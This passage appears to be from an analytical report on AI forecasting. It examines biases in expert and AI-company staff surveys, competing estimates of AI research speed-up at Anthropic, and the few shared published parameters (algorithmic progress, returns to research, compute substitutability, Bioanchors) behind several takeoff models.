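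How a survey recruits its experts can affect their forecasts more than their profession does. In February 2026 the institute put some questions from its economists' study to LEAP, including one about the chance of a "rapid" scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work by 2030. The median economist gave it 10 percent in the separate study and 20 percent in LEAP. Some of that gap may reflect AI progress in the months between the two surveys. Within LEAP, the medians for different professions ranged from 15 to 23 percent, and the middle half of economists ranged from 10 to 30 percent.

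The gaps grow when a group forms around an interest in advanced AI. In their 2014 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups how likely superintelligence was within 30 years of the first human-level AI. The median was 90 percent among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50 percent among the most cited AI researchers. That 40-point gap was about as large as the standard deviation of all respondents' answers, which was 35 points.

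Recent surveys show a similar contrast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest website that attracted people interested in scenarios such as AI 2027. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, whereas the median LEAP expert gave it only a 25 percent chance by 2039. The two surveys defined their milestones differently, so the gap can't be due only to who was surveyed.

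Question wording could account for much of the difference between communities' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance, and the other half for its probability by certain years. Both groups came from the same population and were forecasting the same event, but the 50 percent date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. A forecaster who takes a median from a survey is therefore choosing both a community and a form of question, and readers who see only the date can't separate their effects.

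### Wide disagreement and shared error

These experts disagree more than they probably would if they were all repeating a few people's views. Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. Two experts who shared these median views would therefore differ about twelvefold if one expected slow progress and the other rapid.

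This disagreement shows that the community isn't uniform, but its members could still share an error. Suppose three forecasters expect an event in 2030, 2040 and 2060, and it happens in 2028. All three were too late, despite their disagreement. A misconception that made every forecast ten years later would leave the gaps between them unchanged, so the spread of the forecasts can't reveal it.

A few of LEAP's questions now have something close to an outcome. In 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, six of them unsolved at the time. The middle half of the experts ranged from 3 to 20 percent, and the 90th percentile was 45 percent. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one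 of the six, appeared in November 2026. It was found with the help of AI. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey had erred in the same direction. Their pooled forecast reached a 50 percent chance of AI solving such a problem only after 27 years.

The low forecasts were partly justified. Many LEAP experts had expected nothing official by 2027 because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The panel's question about FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, had no such constraint. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on its three easier tiers by the end of 2030, and only 23 percent of experts expected a score of 90 percent or more. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier. The two questions are closely related, so they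 are better evidence of one shared surprise about mathematics than of two separate ones.

Forecasts on other subjects show a similar pattern. In the panel's spring 2026 wave, experts, superforecasters and the public forecast the longest time horizon an AI would reach by the end of the year, measured at 80 percent success instead of 50. Their medians were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks later, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours. In an earlier tournament, held in 2022 and described by Hadshar, the institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months of forecasting and debate. A small group of AI experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but Murphy and colleagues report that by 2025 both groups had significantly underestimated it.

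Experts who have never met can make the same mistake because they start from the same information. Murphy and colleagues found that panellists with high forecasts on the Millennium question most often cited the same remark in their written reasons, Hassabis's statement in January 2025 that DeepMind was "close to solving" one of the problems. The panel also forecast how much of Americans' working time would involve generative AI by 2030, and all the experts saw a starting figure of 2 percent. That figure came from an early version of a paper, and the later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. Anyone who extrapolated from the first figure started at about half of the better estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a given number, among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

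Forecasts that rely on similar people can still be accurate. The participants in the AI Digest survey were more alike than the members of LEAP's panel, and three quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI. Yet Epoch AI found that their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most of the 2025 benchmarks.

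## Are estimates from inside AI companies biased in one direction?

Staff at AI companies probably overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. But other pressures lower their employers' official judgments about the overall pace of AI progress, so the direction of the bias depends on the question. Forecasters also use staff estimates to work out how quickly the speed-up is growing, which requires knowing whether the bias has changed over time.

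### What insiders can see

AI companies' staff use new models before anyone else. Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later and gave access only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Apart from those partners and a few outside testers, only Anthropic's staff could see how much it helped with AI research.

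AI companies also have data that outsiders lack. Anthropic can count the code changes its engineers complete, study logs of how they use its models, and interview the people behind a particular advance. Much of this never leaves the company. For example, Mythos Preview scored above the trend of earlier models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the result to human researchers, not help from AI. The company based this on interviews with the people involved, which it considered its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. Anthropic also relied partly on unpublished internal measures of research acceleration when it assessed a later model, Claude Mythos 5.

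However, no single insider sees everything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that his advantage over outsiders now comes mostly from seeing what happens inside the company. He added that running a company of 2,500 people makes it hard to have concrete research insights of his own. An engineer, by contrast, may know how much faster one task has become but not whether the company's progress depended on it.

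### Why staff may overstate the speed-up

Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, so they gain when investors expect AI to improve quickly. Reporting a large speed-up from AI is also good advertising for their employer. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amodei admits that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure. People who doubt that AI will matter much are also less likely to take a job at an AI company. Employees can sincerely believe their estimates and still share these biases.

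Survey methods can add to the problem. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported an average productivity gain of 50 percent from using Claude. About half had answered posts in the company's chat channels. The rest were among 207 people the organisers messaged directly, 31 percent of whom replied. Anthropic (2025) warned that enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. The answers were not anonymous, so some people may have exaggerated how much the company's product helped them.

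People also misjudge their own speed when they have no such incentives. In July 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Expressed as uplift, they thought they were working at 1.25x their normal speed when the true figure was about 0.84x.

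Anthropic replied that the conditions METR linked to the slowdown, such as large and familiar codebases, match the work that its own staff prefer not to delegate. It also pointed out that its engineers each completed 67 percent more code changes per day when their teams adopted Claude Code, its coding tool. This measure is more objective than a survey, but it gives a major feature and a minor repair equal weight. In the same survey, staff estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their AI-assisted work without AI. Some of that work was useful, and some was tidying that people do only when it takes almost no effort.

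### What does "4x" mean?

In early 2026, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI help. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (A geometric mean multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, so a few very high answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary average. For 2x and 8x, it is 4x instead of 5x.) Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result was consistent with its own experience of the model.

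Its April system card gave neither the number of respondents nor the exact question. The same document described a separate survey of 18 people on whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of improving the software around it.

The system card for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave more detail on the 4x survey and how Anthropic interprets it. It also covered a longer survey about what Mythos Preview could replace. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi noted a wide gap between the share of staff who thought the model was already at that level and the share who expected it to be within three months. Most did not expect it to fully replace an entry-level researcher. They were almost evenly divided on whether it would manage ambiguous week-long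 tasks, but thought it would probably manage well-defined ones.

A speed-up of 4x can mean several different things. Ryan Greenblatt listed four of them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

- How much faster would staff have to work without AI to make up for losing it? He calls this serial labour acceleration.
- How many times more staff would the company need to make up for losing AI? The same AI gets a higher number on this measure, because doubling the number of workers is less useful than doubling everyone's speed.
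- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
- What fraction of the work does AI do? An AI that does 90 percent of the work speeds things up by much less than 10x, since people still have to instruct it and check the results.

The question is probably easiest to answer under the third meaning, which can produce high numbers. Suppose an engineer finishes work in a 40-hour week that would have taken 160 hours by hand, and reports a 4x speedup. If 100 of those 160 hours were for tools and tidying that she would never have done by hand, the remaining work would have taken her 60 hours. AI let her do 1.5 times as much of that work in the week, plus some extras of uncertain value.

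Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview's serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would put it nearer to 1.5x than to 4x. His guess drew partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, so it was not independent of the company. If he became convinced that the serial labour acceleration was really 4x, his median date for an Automated Coder would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years away.

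Individual gains also do not add up to an equal gain for the company. If engineers write code four times faster but colleagues review it only 1.5 times faster, reviewing soon limits the overall speed. The company can recover some of the loss by moving people to reviewing. Someone who has just started using a new model is likely to think first of the tasks that used to fill their day and now take minutes, and may not yet have noticed which slower tasks have replaced them.

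### Why a company may understate its progress

Anthropic has a reason to want the overall effect of AI to look small. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic reported that a model had crossed this threshold, it would be admitting to a serious risk and might attract regulators' attention.

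The April system card gave a high estimate of individual productivity and a low estimate of its effect on progress. According to Anthropic, the 4x uplift in productivity less than doubled overall progress, and doubling progress would require an uplift of about 40x. Part of the reasoning is sound, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster does not give them more of it.

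Greenblatt thinks AI progress would double at a labour speed-up far below Anthropic's 40x. In his formula, the speed of software research is labour speed raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a 4x labour speed-up makes software research about 2.15 times faster. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times faster, and doubling it would take a labour speed-up of 5.3x. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would change the 5.3x to about 21x or 3.7x. Even 21x is only about half of Anthropic's figure, and if 3.7x is right, a true 4x speed-up would already more than double progress. But Greenblatt allows that the survey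 may have mostly captured people's general impressions. In that case, Anthropic may have meant that progress would double by the time staff reported 40x.

Anthropic's corrections to staff reports also went in only one direction. When employees said in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, the company investigated and found that each contribution was smaller than it first seemed, or different. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias, since nobody looked for contributions that staff had underrated. It also suspected that the high answers in the 18-person survey would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had for the previous model. Respondents probably did misunderstand the question, but discussing their answers with an employer that prefers a lower number biases the correction downward.

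Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by thezvi, acknowledged this problem when discussing safety assessments in general. He thought outsiders would find it easier to trust a simple check by an AI than the subjective judgment of a person assessing a messy question under pressure to reach the favourable answer.

Investors give companies another reason to be cautious. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that a company could go bankrupt if its forecast of AI growth is wrong by a single year, because it has to pay for data centres in advance. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a LessWrong review of the same interview, points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue projections have consistently been too low. The reviewer suspects that the companies deliberately set low projections so that they can beat them. A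 single company could thus understate its future revenue to investors and its effect on AI progress to safety assessors, while its staff overstate how much its product helps them.

### Comparing the estimates

Staff surveys gave the highest estimates of the speed-up from AI, and studies that measured people's work gave the lowest. But the estimates do not all measure the same thing.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
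|---|---|---|
| Developers in METR's 2025 trial, by their own estimate | Coding tasks | 1.25x |
| The same developers, as METR measured them | Coding tasks | 0.84x |
| METR's later developer study | Coding tasks | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Anthropic staff, August 2025 | Their own productivity | 1.5x (mean) |
| Anthropic staff on Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Their own productivity | 2x (median), 2.5x (mean) |
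| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Their own productivity | 4x (geometric mean) |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Total factor" speed-up | 1.15x to 1.2x |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | All labour at Anthropic | 1.55x |
| Greenblatt, as Kokotajlo cited him in August 2026 | All AI research labour | 1.7x |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Coding | 2x |

METR's later study probably included too few AI enthusiasts and Anthropic's surveys too many, so their selection biases run in opposite directions. The true figure for coding is therefore likely to be between 1.2x and 4x, a range that includes almost every position in the debate.

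Amodei's estimate of the speed-up from AI is much lower than his staff's. In the interview with Patel, he said that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. At about the same time, 16 employees reported productivity gains from Claude Opus 4.6 of 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. If Amodei meant the company's overall progress, most of the gap comes from measuring different things, since his figure then corresponds to a labour speed-up of about 1.45x to 1.6x in Greenblatt's formula. That is still below the staff median of 2x.

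### Does a constant bias cancel out?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used Anthropic's staff surveys to estimate how quickly coding uplift was growing. The survey estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The estimated gain (uplift minus one) therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every 2.0 months.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought Anthropic's employees probably overestimated the uplift, but argued that the growth in uplift was real unless the employees' bias had also grown significantly. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still correctly measures how much a room has warmed. Whether the same is true of uplift estimates depends on the form of the bias.

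The last column of this table includes a correction for Mythos Preview being above the long-term trend. The forecasters treated it as if it had appeared when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthens the seven months to about twelve and a half.

| Kind of bias | True uplift at first | True uplift at the end | Doubling time | With the trend correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months | 3.5 months |
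| Staff always triple the gain | 1.08x | 2x | 2.0 months | 3.5 months |
| Staff always multiply the uplift by 1.2 | 1.04x | 3.33x | 1.2 months | 2.2 months |
| Staff are right at first, but later report 2x as 4x | 1.25x | 2x | 3.5 months | 6.3 months |

As Kokotajlo and his co-authors argued, the growth rate is unaffected if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. If they instead exaggerate the uplift itself by a constant factor, true growth is faster than the surveys suggest. Correcting for that exaggeration removes most of the small gain at the start, cutting it from 0.25 to 0.04, but only a modest part of the large gain at the end. Forecasters who had today's uplift right but trusted the surveys' growth rate would then expect the Automated Coder too late.

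The developers in METR's trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by as much when they reported 1.25x, AI was actually slowing them down, and the doubling time can't be calculated because the gain is negative.

In the second and fourth cases, the true uplift at the end is 2x, but the growth rates differ. No one can tell from today's uplift which case is right without also knowing how large the bias was at the start, when the gain was small and hardest to measure. Amodei's two figures have the same weakness. A rise from 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent in six months implies a doubling every three to four months, close to the AI Futures Project's corrected 3.5 months. If the first figure had been 8 percent instead of "maybe" 5, the doubling time would be between 4.5 and 6.6 months.

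There are good reasons to think the bias has grown. The more that AI can do with little effort, the more people use it for work they would never have done by hand. This widens the gap between how long last week's work would have taken without AI and the value of the help. Staff who have used AI for everything for a year may also no longer know how fast they would be without it, and some in the August 2025 survey worried that their skills were fading. But METR's 2025 trial received a lot of attention and may have made people more careful when rating their own speed.

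The surveys also differ in ways unrelated to bias. Anthropic reported a mean in August 2025 and a geometric mean in April 2026, and surveyed different groups of staff. The doubling time also depends on which survey is the starting point. If it is the August 2025 survey, which reported 1.5x eight months before the Mythos Preview survey, instead of the one that reported 1.25x, the gain doubles every 3.1 months instead of every 2.0, before any correction.

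### From the survey to the forecast

In the forecasters' simple model, uplift has to rise from 2x to 20x, which takes about four and a quarter doublings. At the surveys' uncorrected rate of 2.0 months per doubling, this would take about eight months from August 2026. With the correction for Mythos Preview, it would take 15 months, until November 2027. If the bias also grew as in the table's last row, it would take 27 months, until November 2028. The same reported figures therefore give dates a year apart, depending on the form of the bias.

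Kokotajlo's median doubling time of five months lies between those last two cases. His figures also imply how large uplift was in the past. If uplift was 2x in August 2026 and the gain above 1x had doubled every five months, uplift was about 1.22x eleven months earlier, close to the 1.25x in the first survey. In April 2026 it would have been about 1.57x, when Anthropic's staff reported 4x. (Mythos Preview was a jump above the trend, so his actual estimate for April might have been somewhat higher.) On his numbers, the first survey was nearly right and the second exaggerated the gain about fivefold, so the bias grew a great deal between them.

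The April uplift of 1.57x is almost the same as Greenblatt's 1.55x for all labour, but the match is not independent support for Kokotajlo's parameters. Kokotajlo chose the five months partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland, and he had seen Greenblatt's later estimate of 1.7x when he set the starting uplift. Greenblatt relied partly on what Anthropic's employees told him. If those employees share a misconception about how much AI helps them, discounting the survey removes only some of the resulting error from the forecast.

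## Which published estimates are used in several models at once?

At least six inputs, drawn from only a few published studies, recur across models of AI progress: how fast algorithms improve, METR's time-horizon trend, the returns to software research, how far researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, the growth of laboratory staff, and the compute that advanced AI would need.

Two works with ties to Epoch AI supply many of the numbers for the models discussed here. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured how quickly training became more efficient, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns to research. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, simulates the spread of AI automation through the economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in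 the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, is likely. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, treat such an explosion as a random process and calculate how uncertain its date would be, using figures from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and 21 co-authors.

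| Parameter | Original study | Underlying data | Models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Ho and colleagues | Test scores of about 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Tadepalli; AI 2027 and GATE assume a similar smooth trend |
| Time-horizon trend | METR, 2025, with later revisions | Success rates on tasks that skilled humans have timed | AI 2027, the AI Futures Model, Tadepalli |
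| Returns to software research | Ho and Whitfill, among others | Counts of research papers, and rates of software progress | Chan and co-authors, then Li and colleagues |
| Substitutability of compute and labour | None specific to AI research | Economy-wide studies of machines and workers | Davidson's takeoff model, GATE, Tadepalli |
| Laboratory headcount | Ho and Whitfill; Epoch AI | Staff numbers since late 2022 | Ho and Whitfill, Tadepalli |
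| Compute requirement | Cotra, 2020 | Comparisons with the brain and with evolution | Davidson's takeoff model, GATE |

Many of these sources also share authors. Parker Whitfill co-wrote studies that inform three of Tadepalli's six inputs. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on the language-model study, an earlier one about computer vision, and GATE. Tom Davidson, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who all build forecasts, gave feedback on the language-model study. But sources that share an author can still disagree. Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress and the most serious challenge to it.

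### How fast do algorithms improve?

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, debates about when human-level AI will arrive, and whether automating AI research would speed it up, depend heavily on the rate of software progress. The standard estimate of that rate comes from Ho and colleagues. They used language models' results on two long-established collections of text to fit an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its size and the amount of its training data, with a term that lets each unit of size and data count for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

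Economists express such growth as a continuous yearly rate, where 0.69 means one doubling a year. When the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, the rate is 0.99, so the same compute achieves about 2.7 times as much as the year before.

Compute budgets grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023 while algorithms also improved, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the two effects hard to separate. Extrapolating their trend gives a 22,000x gain from better algorithms over those years, but they never observed even a 10,000x gain in their data. They also warned that some innovations may bring little benefit to small models.

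Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, with at most 29 million weights, and measured how much more compute the models needed when modern innovations were removed. Most innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. The individual gains multiply to 21.7x, but the combined innovations improved efficiency by 7.9x.

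The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale, from needing about 8 times less compute than the LSTM at a low accuracy to 29 times less at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023's models, the advantage was 352x for an early form of the Transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a better way to balance a model's size against its training data, added another 3.7x at that scale. Together the two made up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

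The table gives four estimates of how fast algorithms improved. The rates for Gundlach and colleagues' figures average each gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023.

| What the figure covers | Total gain | Yearly rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: all progress in training efficiency | 22,000x (2014–2023) | 0.99 | 2.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues: the innovations they reviewed, at 2023 scale | 3,360x | 0.74 | 2.1x |
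| The same group: innovations at tiny scale, plus better data and text processing | 76x | 0.39 | 1.5x |
| The same group: only innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6x | 0.09 | 1.1x |

The 0.99 and 0.09 figures differ elevenfold, but they measure different things. The 0.99 covers everything that reduced the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. The 0.09, which Tadepalli calculated from Gundlach and colleagues' results, leaves out the Transformer, even though the Transformer also helps small models. It also leaves out improvements in data and text processing, because Gundlach and colleagues considered the estimates of those too uncertain. Adding them back at the values in their paper would raise 0.09 to about 0.23, so 0.09 is probably too low even for a company with very little compute.

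An error in the estimated rate of software progress can matter little to a timelines model and a great deal to a takeoff model. Suppose an advanced AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and training compute keeps growing about 4.5x a year, as it has recently. With Ho and colleagues' rate, the wait is 2.8 years. With Gundlach and colleagues' 0.74, it is only slightly longer, at 3.1 years, because growing compute keeps producing the gains that depend on scale. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen with fixed compute. Software alone would then take 7 years to provide the factor of 1,000 at a rate of 0.99, 18 years at 0.39 and 77 years at 0.09, before counting any speed-up from AI researchers.

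Gundlach and colleagues say that AI 2027 and GATE, among others, assume smooth gains in efficiency whatever the level of compute. They also show that the measured rate depends on the baseline. For example, if a series of ever larger Transformers all include one further innovation worth a constant 2x, their efficiency grows 63 percent a year measured against the LSTM but doesn't grow at all measured against ordinary Transformers.

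Their 3,360x total is extrapolated from small experiments to vastly larger training runs, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930x, apparently from another version of the paper, but both versions attribute the same 2.6x to innovations that work at every scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another interpretation of the same evidence. It accepts that past gains favoured large scales but suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to those scales because compute was growing. If so, researchers with fixed compute might look for and find improvements that suit the scale they have. Neither 0.99 nor 0.09 would then predict what happens when compute stops growing.

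Ho and colleagues gave the 22,000x gain for 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues cite it for 2012 to 2023, alongside a growth rate of 2.83x a year. At that rate, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000x, and Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360x would fall short of it by a factor of 28, not the 6.5 they report.

### Returns to software research

Returns to software research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. When AI runs twice as efficiently, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

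Li and colleagues describe a calculation by Chan and co-authors in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before, so the second and third take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and the model reaches infinity after 19 months. Chan and co-authors treat this as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. If r were 0.83 and all else stayed the same, the second and third doublings would take 5.1 and 5.7 months.

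The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli divides 0.92 by 0.86 and gets 1.07. This assumes that both have grown steadily, and any error in either rate carries over into r. With the same 0.86 for research input, Ho and colleagues' software efficiency estimate of 0.99 gives an r of 1.15, while Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 0.09 gives 0.10.

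Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to a study of how quickly the cost of running AI at a given level has fallen, and a sixth goes to each of the 0.99, the 0.09 and a rate from computer vision. Dropping the 0.09 and rescaling the other weights would raise r from 1.07 to 1.26.

Ho and Whitfill tried two measures of research input. The first is the number of papers published in a field, which allows for some researchers producing more than others. They compared its growth with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The second measure combines staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 and compute spending at 1.3. Weighting compute by two thirds, its rough share of research spending, gives a growth rate of 1.15 for the combined input. Software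 efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth, is about 0.96.

The central estimates in the literature, as Tadepalli lists them, run from about 0.8 to 4 and are based on quite different kinds of software. They include one by Ho and Whitfill, one by Erdil and colleagues, and two by Davidson, one with Daniel Eth and one with Thomas Houlden. The estimate with Houlden is from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

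| Kind of software | Source | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Forethought, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson, 2025 | none | 1–4 |
| Mixed | Tadepalli, 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

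Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1, and only the chess estimate has a central value below 1. The two computer vision estimates have nearly the same central value, but because both come from one field, they support a claim about language models less than estimates from two different fields would.

All these estimates could also be wrong in the same way. Ho and Whitfill point out that counts of language-model papers miss ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which were inspired by computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. The underlying model, by the economist Charles Jones, was meant for whole economies whose inputs grow a few percent a year. It also sets no limit on how much research can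 happen in parallel, so it implies that a huge number of AI researchers would produce unlimited progress almost at once.

The largest correction is for compute. If AI companies automate their researchers but have no extra compute for experiments, only the labour part of research input grows. Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of one third, which divides every estimate of r by three and puts them all below 1. The language-model estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63. With the labour weight of 0.55 that Ryan Greenblatt used for Anthropic, it would instead be 1.04, just enough for an explosion.

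### An interval that lost its label

Li and colleagues illustrate uncertainty about r with a 90 percent interval from 0.727 to 2.094. They credit it to a note in Chan and co-authors' working paper and call it "one estimate", without saying what kind of software it concerns. Rounded to two decimals, it matches the interval that Tadepalli lists for Ho and Whitfill's estimate from computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for language models is clearly different, at 1.07 to 3.21. Ho and Whitfill also report 90 percent intervals, so the figure almost certainly comes from computer vision. It passed through two papers before Li and colleagues used it in a calculation about the future of AI in general.

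Li and colleagues fit a bell curve to the logarithm of r so that it matches the interval, and get a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. The same method with the language-model interval gives about 97 percent. Erdil and colleagues' chess estimate, with its reported standard error of 0.15, gives about 13 percent. A reader who sees only the 74 percent can't tell how much it depends on the choice of field.

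Li and colleagues call their numbers illustrations rather than forecasts, and say that the calculation does not validate the interval. Their main results are theorems that hold for any value of r. But the interval affects the numbers a hurried reader would remember, such as a median wait of 17 months for an explosion if r is above 1. Chan's co-authors included Davidson and Eth, who have published their own estimates of r, so a later author who cites all of these works would be citing the same small group of people several times.

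### Borrowed for want of anything better

Some parameters that several models share have not been measured well. One is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input to production can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Above 1, enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. Davidson's takeoff model uses 0.67, GATE uses 0.61 with a range of 0.17 to 0.83, and Korinek and Suh's model uses 0.5.

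These three estimates, which seem to roughly agree, all draw on studies of how the whole economy replaces workers with machinery. Tadepalli, who adopts GATE's 0.61, says that no estimate exists for substitution between AI and human researchers. The nearest evidence is Whitfill and Wu's study of AI companies' research. Its estimate is 2.58 if it counts all research compute and about zero if it counts only experiments near the scale of the largest models, so the data are consistent with anything from no bottleneck to a severe one.

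*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* shows that, under a standard formula, an elasticity of 0.83 means that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. This result is consistent with giving labour and compute equal weight. With the same weights, GATE's 0.61 would limit the speed-up to about 3x. The post also quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of this key parameter. An elasticity estimated from factories and offices could therefore decide a takeoff model's result without any evidence about AI.

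The data on laboratory staff growth are better but have a similar problem of definition. Ho and Whitfill found that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3x a year after ChatGPT's release. A 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues, using Epoch AI's data, reports growth of about 2.4x a year for AI laboratories. Tadepalli averages the two. The figures are close, but OpenAI is presumably in both data sets, and neither is much evidence about researchers elsewhere. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23 percent a year. Using that figure as the research input would raise Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 4.4.

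The compute requirement has the longest history of reuse. Cotra's 2020 report, which respondents in the forum survey called "Bioanchors", estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Since nobody had built such an AI, she used biological comparisons: the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, the computation evolution performed, and neural networks as large as a brain. Davidson, then her colleague, used her work to set the requirement in his 2023 takeoff model. GATE later continued this line of work.

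Three well-known models therefore depend partly on the same set of guesses about brains. Forethought puts recent growth in effective compute at about 10x a year. At that pace, a compute requirement 1,000 times too high would make each model's forecast date about three years too late. Their dates can still differ because the models make different assumptions about investment and automation, but all of them would share the three-year error.

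### Figures that go out of date

Cotra's estimate has lasted partly because nobody can check it until somebody trains such an AI, whereas new measurements quickly replace METR's trend estimates. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Its revised task suite of January 2026 gave doubling times of 196 days (about 6.4 months) for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

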